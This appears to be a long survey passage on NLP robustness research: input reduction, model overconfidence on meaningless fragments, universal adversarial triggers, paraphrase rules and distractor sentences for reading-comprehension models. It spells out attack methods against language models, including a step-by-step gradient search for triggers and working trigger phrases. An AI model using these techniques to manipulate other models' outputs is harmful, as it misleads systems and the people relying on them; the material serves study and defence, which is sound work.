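To test whether people could do the tasks with the reduced texts, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers did the task with the original texts and another with the reduced ones. In a separate test, workers saw the original beside two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one made by deleting words at random. They chose the shortened version they preferred. Choosing each version 50% of the time would mean no preference.

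| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 (F1) | 31.72 (F1) | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

F1 gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one. The model's accuracy on these examples was 100% both before and after the reduction because of how the researchers chose and shortened them.

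The large drops on SQuAD and on entailment support the claim that the reduced texts no longer contain enough information for a person to answer. The evidence from the rest of SNLI is weaker. Workers who could not make sense of a one-word hypothesis may have chosen "neutral" by default, which would keep accuracy on neutral examples steady. Some reduced contradictions also make sense. One premise describes a man with his mouth open, adjusting dials, and the hypothesis "a man is sleeping" was reduced to "sleeping", which is still a good reason to predict a contradiction.

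The preference test is harder to interpret because, with only one or two words left, both versions may be useless to a reader, and workers would then be expected to split evenly. The test does show that the words input reduction keeps look no more meaningful than random ones. On SNLI entailment, workers preferred the random words.

### Confidence on meaningless text

Feng and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the models are overconfident. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving high probability to the right label on well-formed text, but does not penalise high confidence on a fragment. Image researchers had already found that classifiers could be confident about pure noise, and called such inputs rubbish examples. Input reduction turns a valid text into a rubbish example one word at a time, so one can often see which deletion made the text meaningless.

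Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on versions of the SQuAD model saved after every pass through the training data, and the early versions produced similar results to the later ones. This suggests that overtraining is not the cause of these results, even though networks tend to become more overconfident late in training.

Recalibration doesn't seem to help either. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of its predictions at 80% confidence are right. Feng and colleagues expected the usual corrections to fail because they adjust confidence for all inputs, not for particular ones. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested this on RoBERTa with several ways of making texts meaningless. On MNLI, another entailment dataset, the uncalibrated model kept its original label on 60.65% of the texts altered according to gradient scores. The best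 of three calibration methods reduced this only to 59.18%.

One of these alterations resembles input reduction. It ranks the tokens once by gradient and deletes the lower half together, without checking whether the prediction changes. RoBERTa kept its label on 69.4% of MNLI examples and 82.5% of SST sentences, where random guessing would give 33.3% and 50%. Crowd workers judged 85.79% of such texts incomprehensible, compared with 7.83% of unaltered ones. One film description, "a by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise", became "a–n won do to franchise", and RoBERTa labelled both versions negative with 99.96% confidence. The problem therefore extends beyond the recurrent networks of 2018. Across all the alterations, larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa kept their labels slightly more often than the smaller ones.

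### Importance scores that change after one deletion

The other explanation concerns the importance scores. Input reduction had already deleted "contest" from the SQuAD question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" When it then deleted "QuickBooks", "advertisement" dropped from the most important word to the least important. Input reduction therefore deleted "advertisement" next, and eventually only "What" remained.

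This can happen while the confidence barely changes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model's confidence is 0.90 with both words present, 0.89 without "QuickBooks", 0.60 without "advertisement" and 0.88 without either. Removing "QuickBooks" then lowers the confidence by only 0.01, but it reduces the importance of "advertisement" from 0.30 (0.90 − 0.60) to 0.01 (0.89 − 0.88).

In general, with $F$ again standing for the model's confidence in its original prediction, deleting word $a$ lowers the importance of word $b$ by

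$$I(b \mid x) - I(b \mid x_{-a}) = F(x) - F(x_{-a}) - F(x_{-b}) + F(x_{-a,-b}).$$

Removing a word leaves the gradients of the other words unchanged if each word adds a fixed amount to the confidence, whatever the other words are. A heatmap with one shade per word makes this easy to assume, but it isn't true of networks that combine words in more complicated ways. In these networks, a word with a gradient near zero can still strongly influence the gradients of its neighbours. Feng and colleagues call this effect second-order sensitivity because it concerns changes in the gradient itself.

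The words that survive input reduction may not be the ones that looked important at the start. After the first deletion, each word is removed based on its importance score in the shortened question, not the original.

### Training a model to be unsure

Feng and colleagues then tried to repair the overconfidence. They ran input reduction on every training example, collected the shortest results as a set $\tilde{\mathcal X}$, and trained the finished models a little further to maximise

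$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde x \in \tilde{\mathcal X}} \mathbb{H}\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde x)\big).$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability of label $y$, and $\mathbb{H}$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, $-\sum_y f(y \mid \tilde x) \log f(y \mid \tilde x)$. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally likely. The first sum rewards correct answers on normal texts, the second rewards uncertainty on reduced ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

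Reduced SQuAD questions grew from an average of 2.27 words to 4.97, while the model's accuracy on normal questions went from 77.41 to 78.03. Reduced inputs grew less on SNLI, from 1.50 to 2.20 words, and on VQA, from 2.30 to 2.87, again with almost no change in accuracy. The question about Astor's money, which had shrunk to "did", now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", at a confidence of 0.52. "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?" had shrunk to "Who the defeat the", and now shrank to "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game".

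People found the new versions easier to use. Human F1 on reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61, though part of that gain must come from having more words to read. The comparison with random deletion is fairer because both versions have the same length. In that comparison, preference for the reduced SQuAD questions rose from 53.70% to 62.75%. For SNLI entailment it rose from 42.31% to 50.62%, which is still no preference.

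As a control, Feng and colleagues repeated the extra training with randomly shortened texts of the same lengths. This did not make the reduced texts longer, so the particular fragments found by input reduction seem to matter.

Gupta and colleagues got more mixed results when they applied the same kind of training to RoBERTa, a transformer. The share of meaningless texts that kept their original label fell to an average of 35%, but accuracy on normal texts fell by more than one percentage point in some cases. They got a better balance by adding an "invalid" label to the task. On SNLI, the model then detected 98.41% of the meaningless texts with no loss of accuracy, although on MNLI accuracy fell from 87.31% to 85.44%.

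Longer reductions show that a model has learned to be unsure about fragments, but they don't show that it now reads complete questions differently. The only encouraging evidence here is a single example, the AFC Championship question, in which the word "Broncos" remains after reduction.

### Does a fragment explain the original prediction?

The SQuAD model's training data contained no questions like "did", so its confident answer may show only how it behaves on strange input, and nothing about how it answered the full question. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a careful version of this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. It applies equally to faithfulness tests that mask one word after another.

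One example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with a special mask token and records how far the model's confidence falls. The mask token never appeared in the training data for this task, so the model's prediction for it depends largely on chance factors, such as the network's random starting weights, rather than on the data. Two equally good models could therefore give the same word different importance scores, and a reader would wrongly attribute the difference to something the models had learned.

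Hase and colleagues also propose training on shortened texts. For each normal example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six datasets. Their method trains the model to get the answer from whatever words are left, which is nearly the opposite of Feng's remedy of training it not to answer confidently from a fragment. After Hase's training, a confident prediction from "did" would at least reflect something in the data, but it would make no more sense to a human reader.

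The objection seems strong against "did" but weaker against the first step of the Broncos reduction, because deleting one word from nine leaves a question still fairly close to those the model has seen. Hase and colleagues also accept that, for a single trained model, the deletion certainly caused any change that followed. So the model did not need "Broncos" to produce the answer. It may still have used the name in the full question, and relied on "practice" only once the name was deleted.

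There is also some evidence that the fragments are not specific to one network. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI examples to a second model with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Agreement would probably be much lower if confidence on fragments came mainly from random starting values. The dataset is a likelier source, because certain words in SNLI hypotheses go with certain labels often enough that a model can learn the task fairly well without seeing the premises.

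Feng and colleagues did not check whether the words left by input reduction are enough to learn from. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) ran that test on images in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They kept the 5% of pixels that mattered most to a network and blanked the rest. The network classified 92.48% of these images correctly, almost the same as for full images, while four people averaged 19.2%. New networks trained only on the blanked images reached 92.49% on blanked test images, compared with 50.25% when the kept pixels were chosen at random. The selected pixels therefore carried information about the labels, though some of it may have come from the selection itself, which relied on a network already trained on the task.

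One result in the same study supports Hase. A network classified its own blanked images with 94.8% accuracy, but a second copy, trained separately, was only 25.8% accurate on them. The two networks depended on different pixels. Text may be less prone to this, given the 81.3% agreement on SNLI, but the experiments are too different to compare closely.

### From BERT to large language models

Unlike studies in which input reduction left nonsense, *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (Rietzler, Stabinger and colleagues, 2019) reported that most of the reduced texts it discussed had a meaningful interpretation. It used BERT models that judge the sentiment towards one item in a review. Standard BERT labelled "The staff should be a bit more friendly" as positive about the staff, and its reduced text was "friendly", which explains the mistake. A version with extra training on restaurant reviews correctly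 labelled the sentence negative, and its reduced text kept "should", which explains the correction.

Sentiment may suit the method because one word can express an opinion but rarely a question. Rietzler and colleagues also never deleted the words naming the item, and they chose the examples themselves, without outside judges. Feng and colleagues report similar results on sentiment analysis and their other tasks but give no figures, so the disagreement remains unsettled.

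No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiments with human judges on a large language model. The closest recent work, *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026), shortens prompts with delta debugging, a technique programmers use to shrink an input that triggers a bug. It tries deleting large chunks, then smaller ones, and stops when no single remaining piece can be removed. It doesn't use importance scores, so changes in those scores don't affect it.

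Their prompt contained worked examples of how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. A deletion counted only if the model still produced the same formulas for two new pairs of requests, and did so again on a second run. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, an average of 65.3% of the characters in the examples could be deleted (range 38.4% to 87.3%). The models mostly needed the labels, the listed constraints and the formulas, but not the prose around them. The remaining text is much more orderly than "did". However, the new requests stayed intact, so the task was always clear, and a shallow clue is less likely to preserve a whole set of formulas than to preserve a single label.

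Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) report results closer to those of 2018 in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*. They deleted words from prompts to raise accuracy on a whole task, not to preserve one prediction. Pruning an instruction to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" raised InstructGPT's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 81.5% to 86.7%. They found that existing importance measures could not reliably identify the words to prune, and that trying deletions in a different order led to different final prompts, some much better than others. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) had more success with importance scores, preserving most models' performance on four tasks, but it cut only 20% of the prompt, which is roughly the share that is easy to remove.

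A word can also affect a language model's output for reasons unrelated to its meaning. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing every "the" from a prompt had almost no effect on question answering, but removing "a" made the answers worse. The study speculates that models use the positions of such uninformative words to store intermediate results. If so, a high leave-one-out score for "a" would reflect the loss of that storage rather than the word's meaning in the sentence.

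## Attacks that work across a whole dataset

HotFlip and input reduction each work on one text at a time, so their results may hold only for that text. In the review about two lovers, "inadequate" may have reversed the label only because it followed "recommend it to", and we can't tell from one example whether it would do the same in another review.

A universal trigger is a short token sequence that causes a chosen prediction when added to almost any input. Suppose adding the same three words to a thousand film reviews changes the label of most of them. The reviews differ in length, vocabulary and subject, so the change can't depend on the details of any one review. The model must generally treat those words as evidence for the new label. This conclusion applies only to texts like those in the dataset, and only on average, since a trigger may fail on a sizeable minority of inputs.

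### Searching for one trigger

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, set out the search as a minimisation. Write $z$ for the trigger, $t$ for the label the attacker wants and $z \oplus x$ for the text $x$ with the trigger in front. The attacker looks for

$$\min_z \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal D}\big[J(t;\, z \oplus x)\big],$$

the trigger with the lowest average loss for the wrong label over the dataset $\mathcal D$. To turn positive film reviews negative with three words, the search runs as follows:

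1. Put "the the the" in front of every positive review in a batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for Negative at each trigger position and average it over the batch.
3. Use HotFlip's estimate with the averaged gradient to list the 20 most promising words for the first position.
4. Run the model on the batch with each of the 20 and keep the word that gives the lowest loss.
5. Do the same for the other positions, then start again with the new trigger and another batch, until the trigger settles.

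The third step ranks each word $b$ by $(e_b - e_{z_i})^\top \bar g_i$, lowest first, where $\bar g_i$ is the averaged gradient at position $i$. Averaging favours words that help on many reviews. Suppose the gradients for three reviews are (−2, 1), (1.5, 1) and (−1, 1), and that one candidate would move the embedding by (1, 0) and another by (0, −1). On the first review alone, the first candidate looks better because its estimated change in loss is −2, compared with −1 for the second. Over all three reviews, the second candidate ranks higher because its estimate is −1 every time, while the first candidate's estimates of −2, 1.5 and −1 average −0.5.

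The fourth step can use a beam search, which keeps several partial triggers instead of one. This helped little or not at all on classifiers, so Wallace and colleagues kept only one in their word-level attacks on SST and SNLI. Wider beams helped considerably on reading-comprehension models. Restarting the search from random words led to similar losses each time, which suggests that many triggers exploit a weakness about equally well and that a search returns only one of them.

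### Results on film reviews and sentence pairs

The first target was a recurrent network that classified two-label SST with 86.4% accuracy. Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using a list of sentiment words, because they would learn nothing from a trigger such as "amazing". The search found that "zoning tapping fiennes" turned Positive predictions into Negative ones, cutting accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In the other direction, "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. A one-word trigger could cut accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%.

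A second network used ELMo, so the search built a four-character word one character at a time. The result, "u^{b", cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

On SNLI, the attack added one word to the start of the hypothesis. The search for this trigger word used the gradients of two models, ESIM and DA. It left out a third, DA-ELMo, to test whether the triggers would transfer to it. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

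| Correct label | Trigger | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 89.49% → 0.03% | 89.46% → 0.15% | 90.88% → 0.50% |
| Neutral | nobody | 84.62% → 0.53% | 79.71% → 8.45% | 83.04% → 13.61% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 86.31% → 73.31% | 84.80% → 70.93% | 85.17% → 60.67% |

With "nobody" in front, DA labelled 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions. It is unclear whether all those labels are wrong. In an example from *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (Verma and Agarwal, 2024), the premise describes a woman buying food from a street vendor, and the hypothesis becomes "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside". A reader could ignore "nobody" or take it as a garbled denial. Wallace and colleagues report no human labels for such hypotheses, so the fall in accuracy may overstate the number of real errors,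 but it does show how much one word can change the models' predictions.

### Where the SNLI triggers come from

The crowd workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses were each shown a photo caption as the premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that the workers' shortcuts left clues to the label. A worker who needed a contradiction could add a negation, or write that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts any activity in the photo. Without the premises, a simple classifier labelled 67.0% of the test hypotheses correctly, while always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%.

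To find the clues, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}.$$

Suppose a dataset has 300,000 hypotheses, split equally among three labels, and a word occurs in 1,000 of them, 900 of which are contradictions. About 333 would be contradictions by chance, so the ratio of actual to expected is 2.7, and the word's score, the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 0.99. A word that occurred only three times, always in contradictions, would have a ratio of 3 and rank higher on almost no evidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to the count of each word with each label, which lowers the common word's score to about 0.84 and the rare word's to about 0.02.

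Wallace and colleagues ranked every hypothesis word by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label, then checked where ten triggers per label fell in the ranking. "Nobody" had the highest PMI for contradiction, and the other nine contradiction triggers were above the 97th percentile. Eight of the ten neutral triggers were above the 98th percentile; the exceptions were "underpaid" (75th) and "adoptive" (27th). Only five of the ten entailment triggers were above the 95th percentile, and triggers aimed at entailment mostly failed.

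A fairly common word needs only a moderate association to reach a high percentile, because most words in a large vocabulary are rare and the smoothing pushes their scores towards zero.

Wallace and colleagues ran the reverse test, which is stronger evidence. Without using gradients, they chose words with high PMI for contradiction and put them in front of entailment hypotheses. DA's accuracy fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". The result for "tv" is the most informative because the word is not a negation. These drops are also much larger than an arbitrary extra word seems to cause. When Verma and Agarwal added random words from the SNLI vocabulary, the entailment accuracy of ELECTRA-small, a small transformer similar to BERT, fell from 90.23% to 71.20%.

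The same association shows up without an attack. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) applied a variant of leave-one-out importance to an SNLI model and found that "nobody" was the most important word in every contradiction example that contained it.

A model could treat "nobody" as proof of contradiction and lose almost no accuracy on a normal test set, because the word is rare there and the guess is usually right. According to Gururangan and colleagues, the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction each occur in only 0.1% to 3.2% of the contradiction hypotheses in the training data.

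### Why contradictions resist

The five best triggers for contradiction examples lowered accuracy by an average of only 8 percentage points for ESIM, 18 for DA and 19 for DA-ELMo. The models classified hardly any of the attacked examples as entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the hypothesis shares most of its words with the premise. A trigger is the same for every example, so it can't increase the overlap with a particular premise.

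A model could learn this from its training data. Gururangan and colleagues found that in 8.8% of entailments, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other examples.

Verma and Agarwal's results allow a partial test, although they did not measure overlap. They used ESIM to find triggers and tried them on ELECTRA-small, with random words for comparison. The table shows the distribution of the model's predictions.

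| Correct label | Added word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | None | 90.23% | 7.65% | 2.11% |
| | Random | 71.20% | 21.85% | 6.95% |
| | Trigger | 25.78% | 32.93% | 41.29% |
| Neutral | None | 7.33% | 86.70% | 5.97% |
| | Random | 5.97% | 83.98% | 10.05% |
| | Trigger | 0.63% | 25.76% | 73.61% |
| Contradiction | None | 1.31% | 7.63% | 91.06% |
| | Random | 1.41% | 7.03% | 91.57% |
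| | Trigger | 0.60% | 15.76% | 83.63% |

The triggers changed almost no predictions to entailment, as the overlap account predicts. But the triggers that Verma and Agarwal list for neutral and contradiction examples, such as "cats" and "joyously", are themselves associated with neutral or contradiction, so they were unlikely to produce many new entailment predictions. The random words are a fairer test, and they lowered accuracy on entailment examples by 19 points while changing accuracy on the other two labels by less than 3. If a model predicts entailment when the hypothesis repeats the premise's words, any extra word should make that prediction less likely.

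But a model that understood the sentences perfectly might show the same pattern. An extra word often adds a claim, which can stop the hypothesis from being entailed but can't remove a contradiction. If the premise is "a man is running", "a man is sleeping joyously" is as false as "a man is sleeping". Neither study tried copying a word from each premise to the front of its hypothesis, which would help separate the two explanations because it usually raises the overlap without adding a claim. If the model's predictions then changed from contradiction to entailment, overlap would be the better explanation.

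Overlap also doesn't explain why so few contradictions became neutral. Verma and Agarwal attribute this to contradiction hypotheses containing more giveaway words, which keep the model predicting contradiction despite the trigger. They count 312 occurrences of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction, compared with 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. This is probably only part of the explanation. By Gururangan's figures, at most 6.2% of contradictions contain any of the top five words by PMI, yet ELECTRA-small still labelled 83.63% of contradictions correctly under attack. Lower-ranked words would have to account for most of this resistance, and Verma and Agarwal did not compare contradictions that contain giveaway words with ones that don't.

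They then trained the model further on 6,000 examples, half of them with triggers. Entailment accuracy under attack rose from 25.78% to 90.13%, and neutral accuracy from 25.76% to 87.53%. They tested the retrained model on the same attacked examples as before and did not search for new triggers, so the model may have learned only to ignore the old ones.

### Replacement rules that a person can read

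Most people would learn little from reading "zoning tapping fiennes". In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for simple replacement rules, such as "movie → film", that preserve a text's meaning but change many predictions. Their method needs only black-box access to the model.

It starts with single texts. Translation models turn a sentence into Portuguese or French and back again, which yields paraphrases, and the method then checks whether any paraphrase changes the model's prediction. To decide whether a paraphrase $x'$ means the same as the original $x$, it computes

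$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right),$$

where $P(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that the translation models produce $x'$ from $x$. A sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability thinly among them, and dividing by $P(x \mid x)$ corrects for this.

Each successful paraphrase then yields several candidate rules. If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" changes the model's answer, the candidates include "What → Which" and the narrower "What NOUN → Which NOUN". The method discards the first because it also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". A rule has to preserve the meaning in at least 90% of the texts it changes.

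From the remaining rules, the method builds a short list $R$ that aims to maximise

$$\sum_x \max_{r \in R} \; S(x, r(x)) \, A(x, r(x)),$$

where $r(x)$ is the text after the replacement, and $A$ is 1 if the meaning stays the same and the prediction changes, and 0 otherwise. Each text counts only once, for its best rule, so a second rule that breaks the same texts adds little or nothing. Finally, a person reads the list and rejects any rule that alters the meaning.

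| Task | Rule | Correct predictions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | movie → film | 2% |
| Film-review sentiment | is → was | 4% |
| Questions about images | What NOUN → Which NOUN | 3.9% |
| Questions about images | color → colour | 2.2% |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | ? → ?? | 3% |

These percentages are much smaller than the effect of a universal trigger, partly because a rule applies only to texts that contain its words. But nearly every changed prediction is an error, since the original prediction was correct and the meaning hasn't changed. A rule also shows how common a fault is. Sato and colleagues showed a single review whose label changed when "that" replaced "this". In Ribeiro's classifier, a different model, the same replacement reversed 1% of the correct predictions.

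The training data seems to explain why some rules work. The training questions about images all began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How", so the model had never seen one that began with "Which". Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the effect of the "colour" rule to American spelling in the training data.

Twenty-six people with graduate-level training in machine learning or language processing also wrote their own rules, in about 15 minutes per task. Their rules changed 3.0% of correct predictions to incorrect ones on image questions and 3.3% on sentiment, compared with 14.2% and 10.9% for the automatic rules they accepted. But on average they accepted only 8.69 of the 20 automatic rules for image questions, compared with 17.32 of 20 for sentiment. One rejected rule changed "on" to "in", which turned "What is on?" into "What is in?". The method's test for whether a rule preserves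 meaning is therefore too lenient to use without a human check.

Ribeiro and colleagues then applied the accepted rules to the training data and retrained both models. On texts altered by the rules, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for image questions and from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment, with no significant change in ordinary accuracy. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* points out that the rules describe only failures, so they don't explain how the model reaches its correct answers.

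### Triggers that look like English

Other researchers have tried to make the triggers more readable. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) used a text generator to propose phrases. These triggers still lowered accuracy but were harder to detect, both by people and by automatic measures.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the same aim. It keeps the 2019 search but requires the trigger to follow a common grammatical pattern, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and uses GPT-2 to penalise unlikely word sequences. On SST, triggers such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to about 4%. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 89% to 12%, with triggers that included "wondrously radiant vitality".

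These triggers consist mostly of sentiment words, which the 2019 study had excluded. If a review opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and then praises the film, a reader might also hesitate over the label. Even the rerun of the original search, without the grammar rules, returned "sucks lifeless lifeless". The low accuracy shows that a few strong words can outweigh the rest of a review, which is a less serious fault than responding to a word with no clear sentiment, such as "zoning".

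The rerun on SNLI agrees better with the earlier work. "Nobody" cut accuracy on entailment examples to 0.06%, while the most effective trigger for contradictions, "joyously", lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 59.5%. Arockiaraj and colleagues also tried a few words they chose themselves. One of these, "because", which Gururangan and colleagues associate with neutral hypotheses, raised accuracy on neutral examples from 88.1% to 95.7%, so the association can help a model as well as harm it.

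The trigger "mars" seems more likely to turn neutral examples into contradictions than into entailments, as they report. Their evidence is that accuracy on neutral examples fell to 1.4%, but that figure doesn't show which label replaced neutral, and they also used "mars" to turn entailments into contradictions.

They also retrained the sentiment model over 100 rounds, generating new triggers each time. Accuracy on negative reviews with a trigger rose from 3% to 49%, although the abstract gives the starting figure as 12%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews rose slightly, from 82.5% to 83.9%. More than half of the attacks still worked. Some of the gain may come from teaching the model to disregard praise at the start of a review, which is not always desirable. The study cites no work later than 2021 and adds little about current models.

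### A weakness without a known cause

Researchers could explain "nobody" because Gururangan and colleagues had identified which words are associated with each SNLI label. Wallace and colleagues offer no comparable analysis of "zoning tapping fiennes". The words might occur mostly in negative training reviews, or they might be so rare that training left their embeddings in an arbitrary place. They might also work only in combination. Counting the words in the training reviews and testing each one alone would help narrow down the explanation.

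Such a count probably wouldn't help explain "u^{b", which is unlikely to appear in any film review. That trigger may work because of how ELMo's character network represents strings that weren't in its training data. Word associations also only partly explain the triggers for SQuAD.

The problem extends beyond the models of 2019. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) found that one short suffix per dataset changed the decisions of Jev, a commercial model that answers fixed questions about a text, on 43% of unseen documents. A suffix found on one task also worked on tasks with different questions, so a quirk of a single dataset is unlikely to explain the effect. Jev's parameters are private, so outsiders cannot trace the suffix through its layers.

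## Why added text misleads reading-comprehension models

When adding "zoning tapping fiennes" changes a classifier's label, the new label doesn't show how the words changed it. A reading-comprehension model answers by marking a span of text, so a reader can see whether the answer came from the passage or from the added text. Experimenters can also change one feature of the added text at a time and check whether the model still takes its answer from that text.

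### A sentence that almost answers the question

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage and left the question and the right answer unchanged. Their main attack, AddSent, builds the sentence in four steps, starting from a question such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

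1. AddSent changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with a nearby word in embedding space. "ABC" becomes "NBC", and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a list with one fake answer for each of 26 types. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
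4. Five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

AddSent then runs the model with each remaining version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The table shows the Super Bowl attack mentioned earlier, with the passage shortened and the two competing answers in bold.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII? |
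| Passage | Peyton Manning, at 39, is the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl. The earlier record belonged to **John Elway**, who won Super Bowl XXXIII with the Broncos at 38. |
| Distractor | Quarterback **Jeff Dean** had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. |
| Answer before the attack | John Elway |
| Answer after the attack | Jeff Dean (wrong) |

The distractor is about a different game and gives a jersey number instead of an age. The question doesn't mention jerseys, so a crowd worker probably added that detail to make sense of "37".

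HotFlip exploits a model's oversensitivity to small edits. AddSent exploits the opposite fault, which Jia and Liang call overstability. The model treats the added sentence as if it answered the question, even though the sentence is about "Champ Bowl XXXIV" and the question is about "Super Bowl XXXIII".

### Any ten words

Jia and Liang's other attack, AddAny, ignores grammar. It starts with ten random common words and goes through their positions in random order. At each position, it tries another 20 common words and every word in the question, then keeps the word that most lowers the expected F1 score, calculated from the model's probabilities for its possible answers. This can require running the model thousands of times per question. The result is gibberish made largely of words from the question.

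They also tested a variant of each attack. AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random, without running the model. AddCommon works like AddAny but can't use the question's words unless they are common. The table gives results on SQuAD questions for BiDAF, a recurrent network that compares every question word with every passage word.

| Added text | F1 of a single BiDAF model |
|---|---|
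| None | 75.5 |
| AddOneSent | 45.7 |
| AddSent | 34.3 |
| AddCommon | 41.7 |
| AddAny | 4.8 |

Across sixteen published models, AddSent cut the average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4. AddAny differs from AddCommon only in that it can also use the question's words, and this lowers F1 about 37 points further than AddCommon does.

People did much better than the models. Their F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 with AddSent, but only to 89.2 with AddOneSent. The AddOneSent figure is fairer to people. AddSent takes the worst result from up to five versions of a question, each answered by different people, so it also includes ordinary mistakes. When people answered correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, only 27.3% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

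The models' successes also suggest that they match words. In 41.5% of the cases where an ensemble of BiDAF models withstood AddSent, the question shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of the cases where it failed. Models also withstood the attack more often when questions were short. Changing one word of a short question can make the distractor irrelevant, while a long question still shares most of its words with the distractor after the same change.

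AddAny's text is more specific to the model it was generated against than AddSent's. Text that reduced the single BiDAF model to 4.8 left the ensemble at 46.4 and Match-LSTM, a model of a different design, at 58.4. AddSent's sentences for the same BiDAF model left all three between 32.7 and 37.4. AddSent therefore seems to exploit a weakness that these models share, while AddAny also exploits weaknesses particular to one model.

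### What retraining teaches

SQuAD may encourage models to choose sentences built like the question. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, point out that most answers in the dataset are in such sentences, so training rarely penalises a model for choosing one.

To make BiDAF more robust, Jia and Liang added distractors to its training data, which raised its F1 under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractor to the start of the passage and used new fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it had seen.

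Wang and Bansal confirmed this on a stronger model. They then removed the shortcuts by placing each training distractor at a random point in the passage and drawing its fake answer at random from all SQuAD answers of the right type. The table shows F1 for three kinds of training.

| Training data | No distractor | Distractor at the end | Distractor at the start | At the start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
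| SQuAD | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 46.85 |
| With varied distractors | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 77.06 |

A test with AddSent alone would have ranked the second model above the third. Even the third was tested only on distractors from the AddSent family, so its scores don't show that it understands passages better in general. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019) tried less targeted training in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*. They found that adding small perturbations to BERT's embeddings during training improved ordinary accuracy but hardly helped against artificial distractors.

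### One trigger, changed one feature at a time

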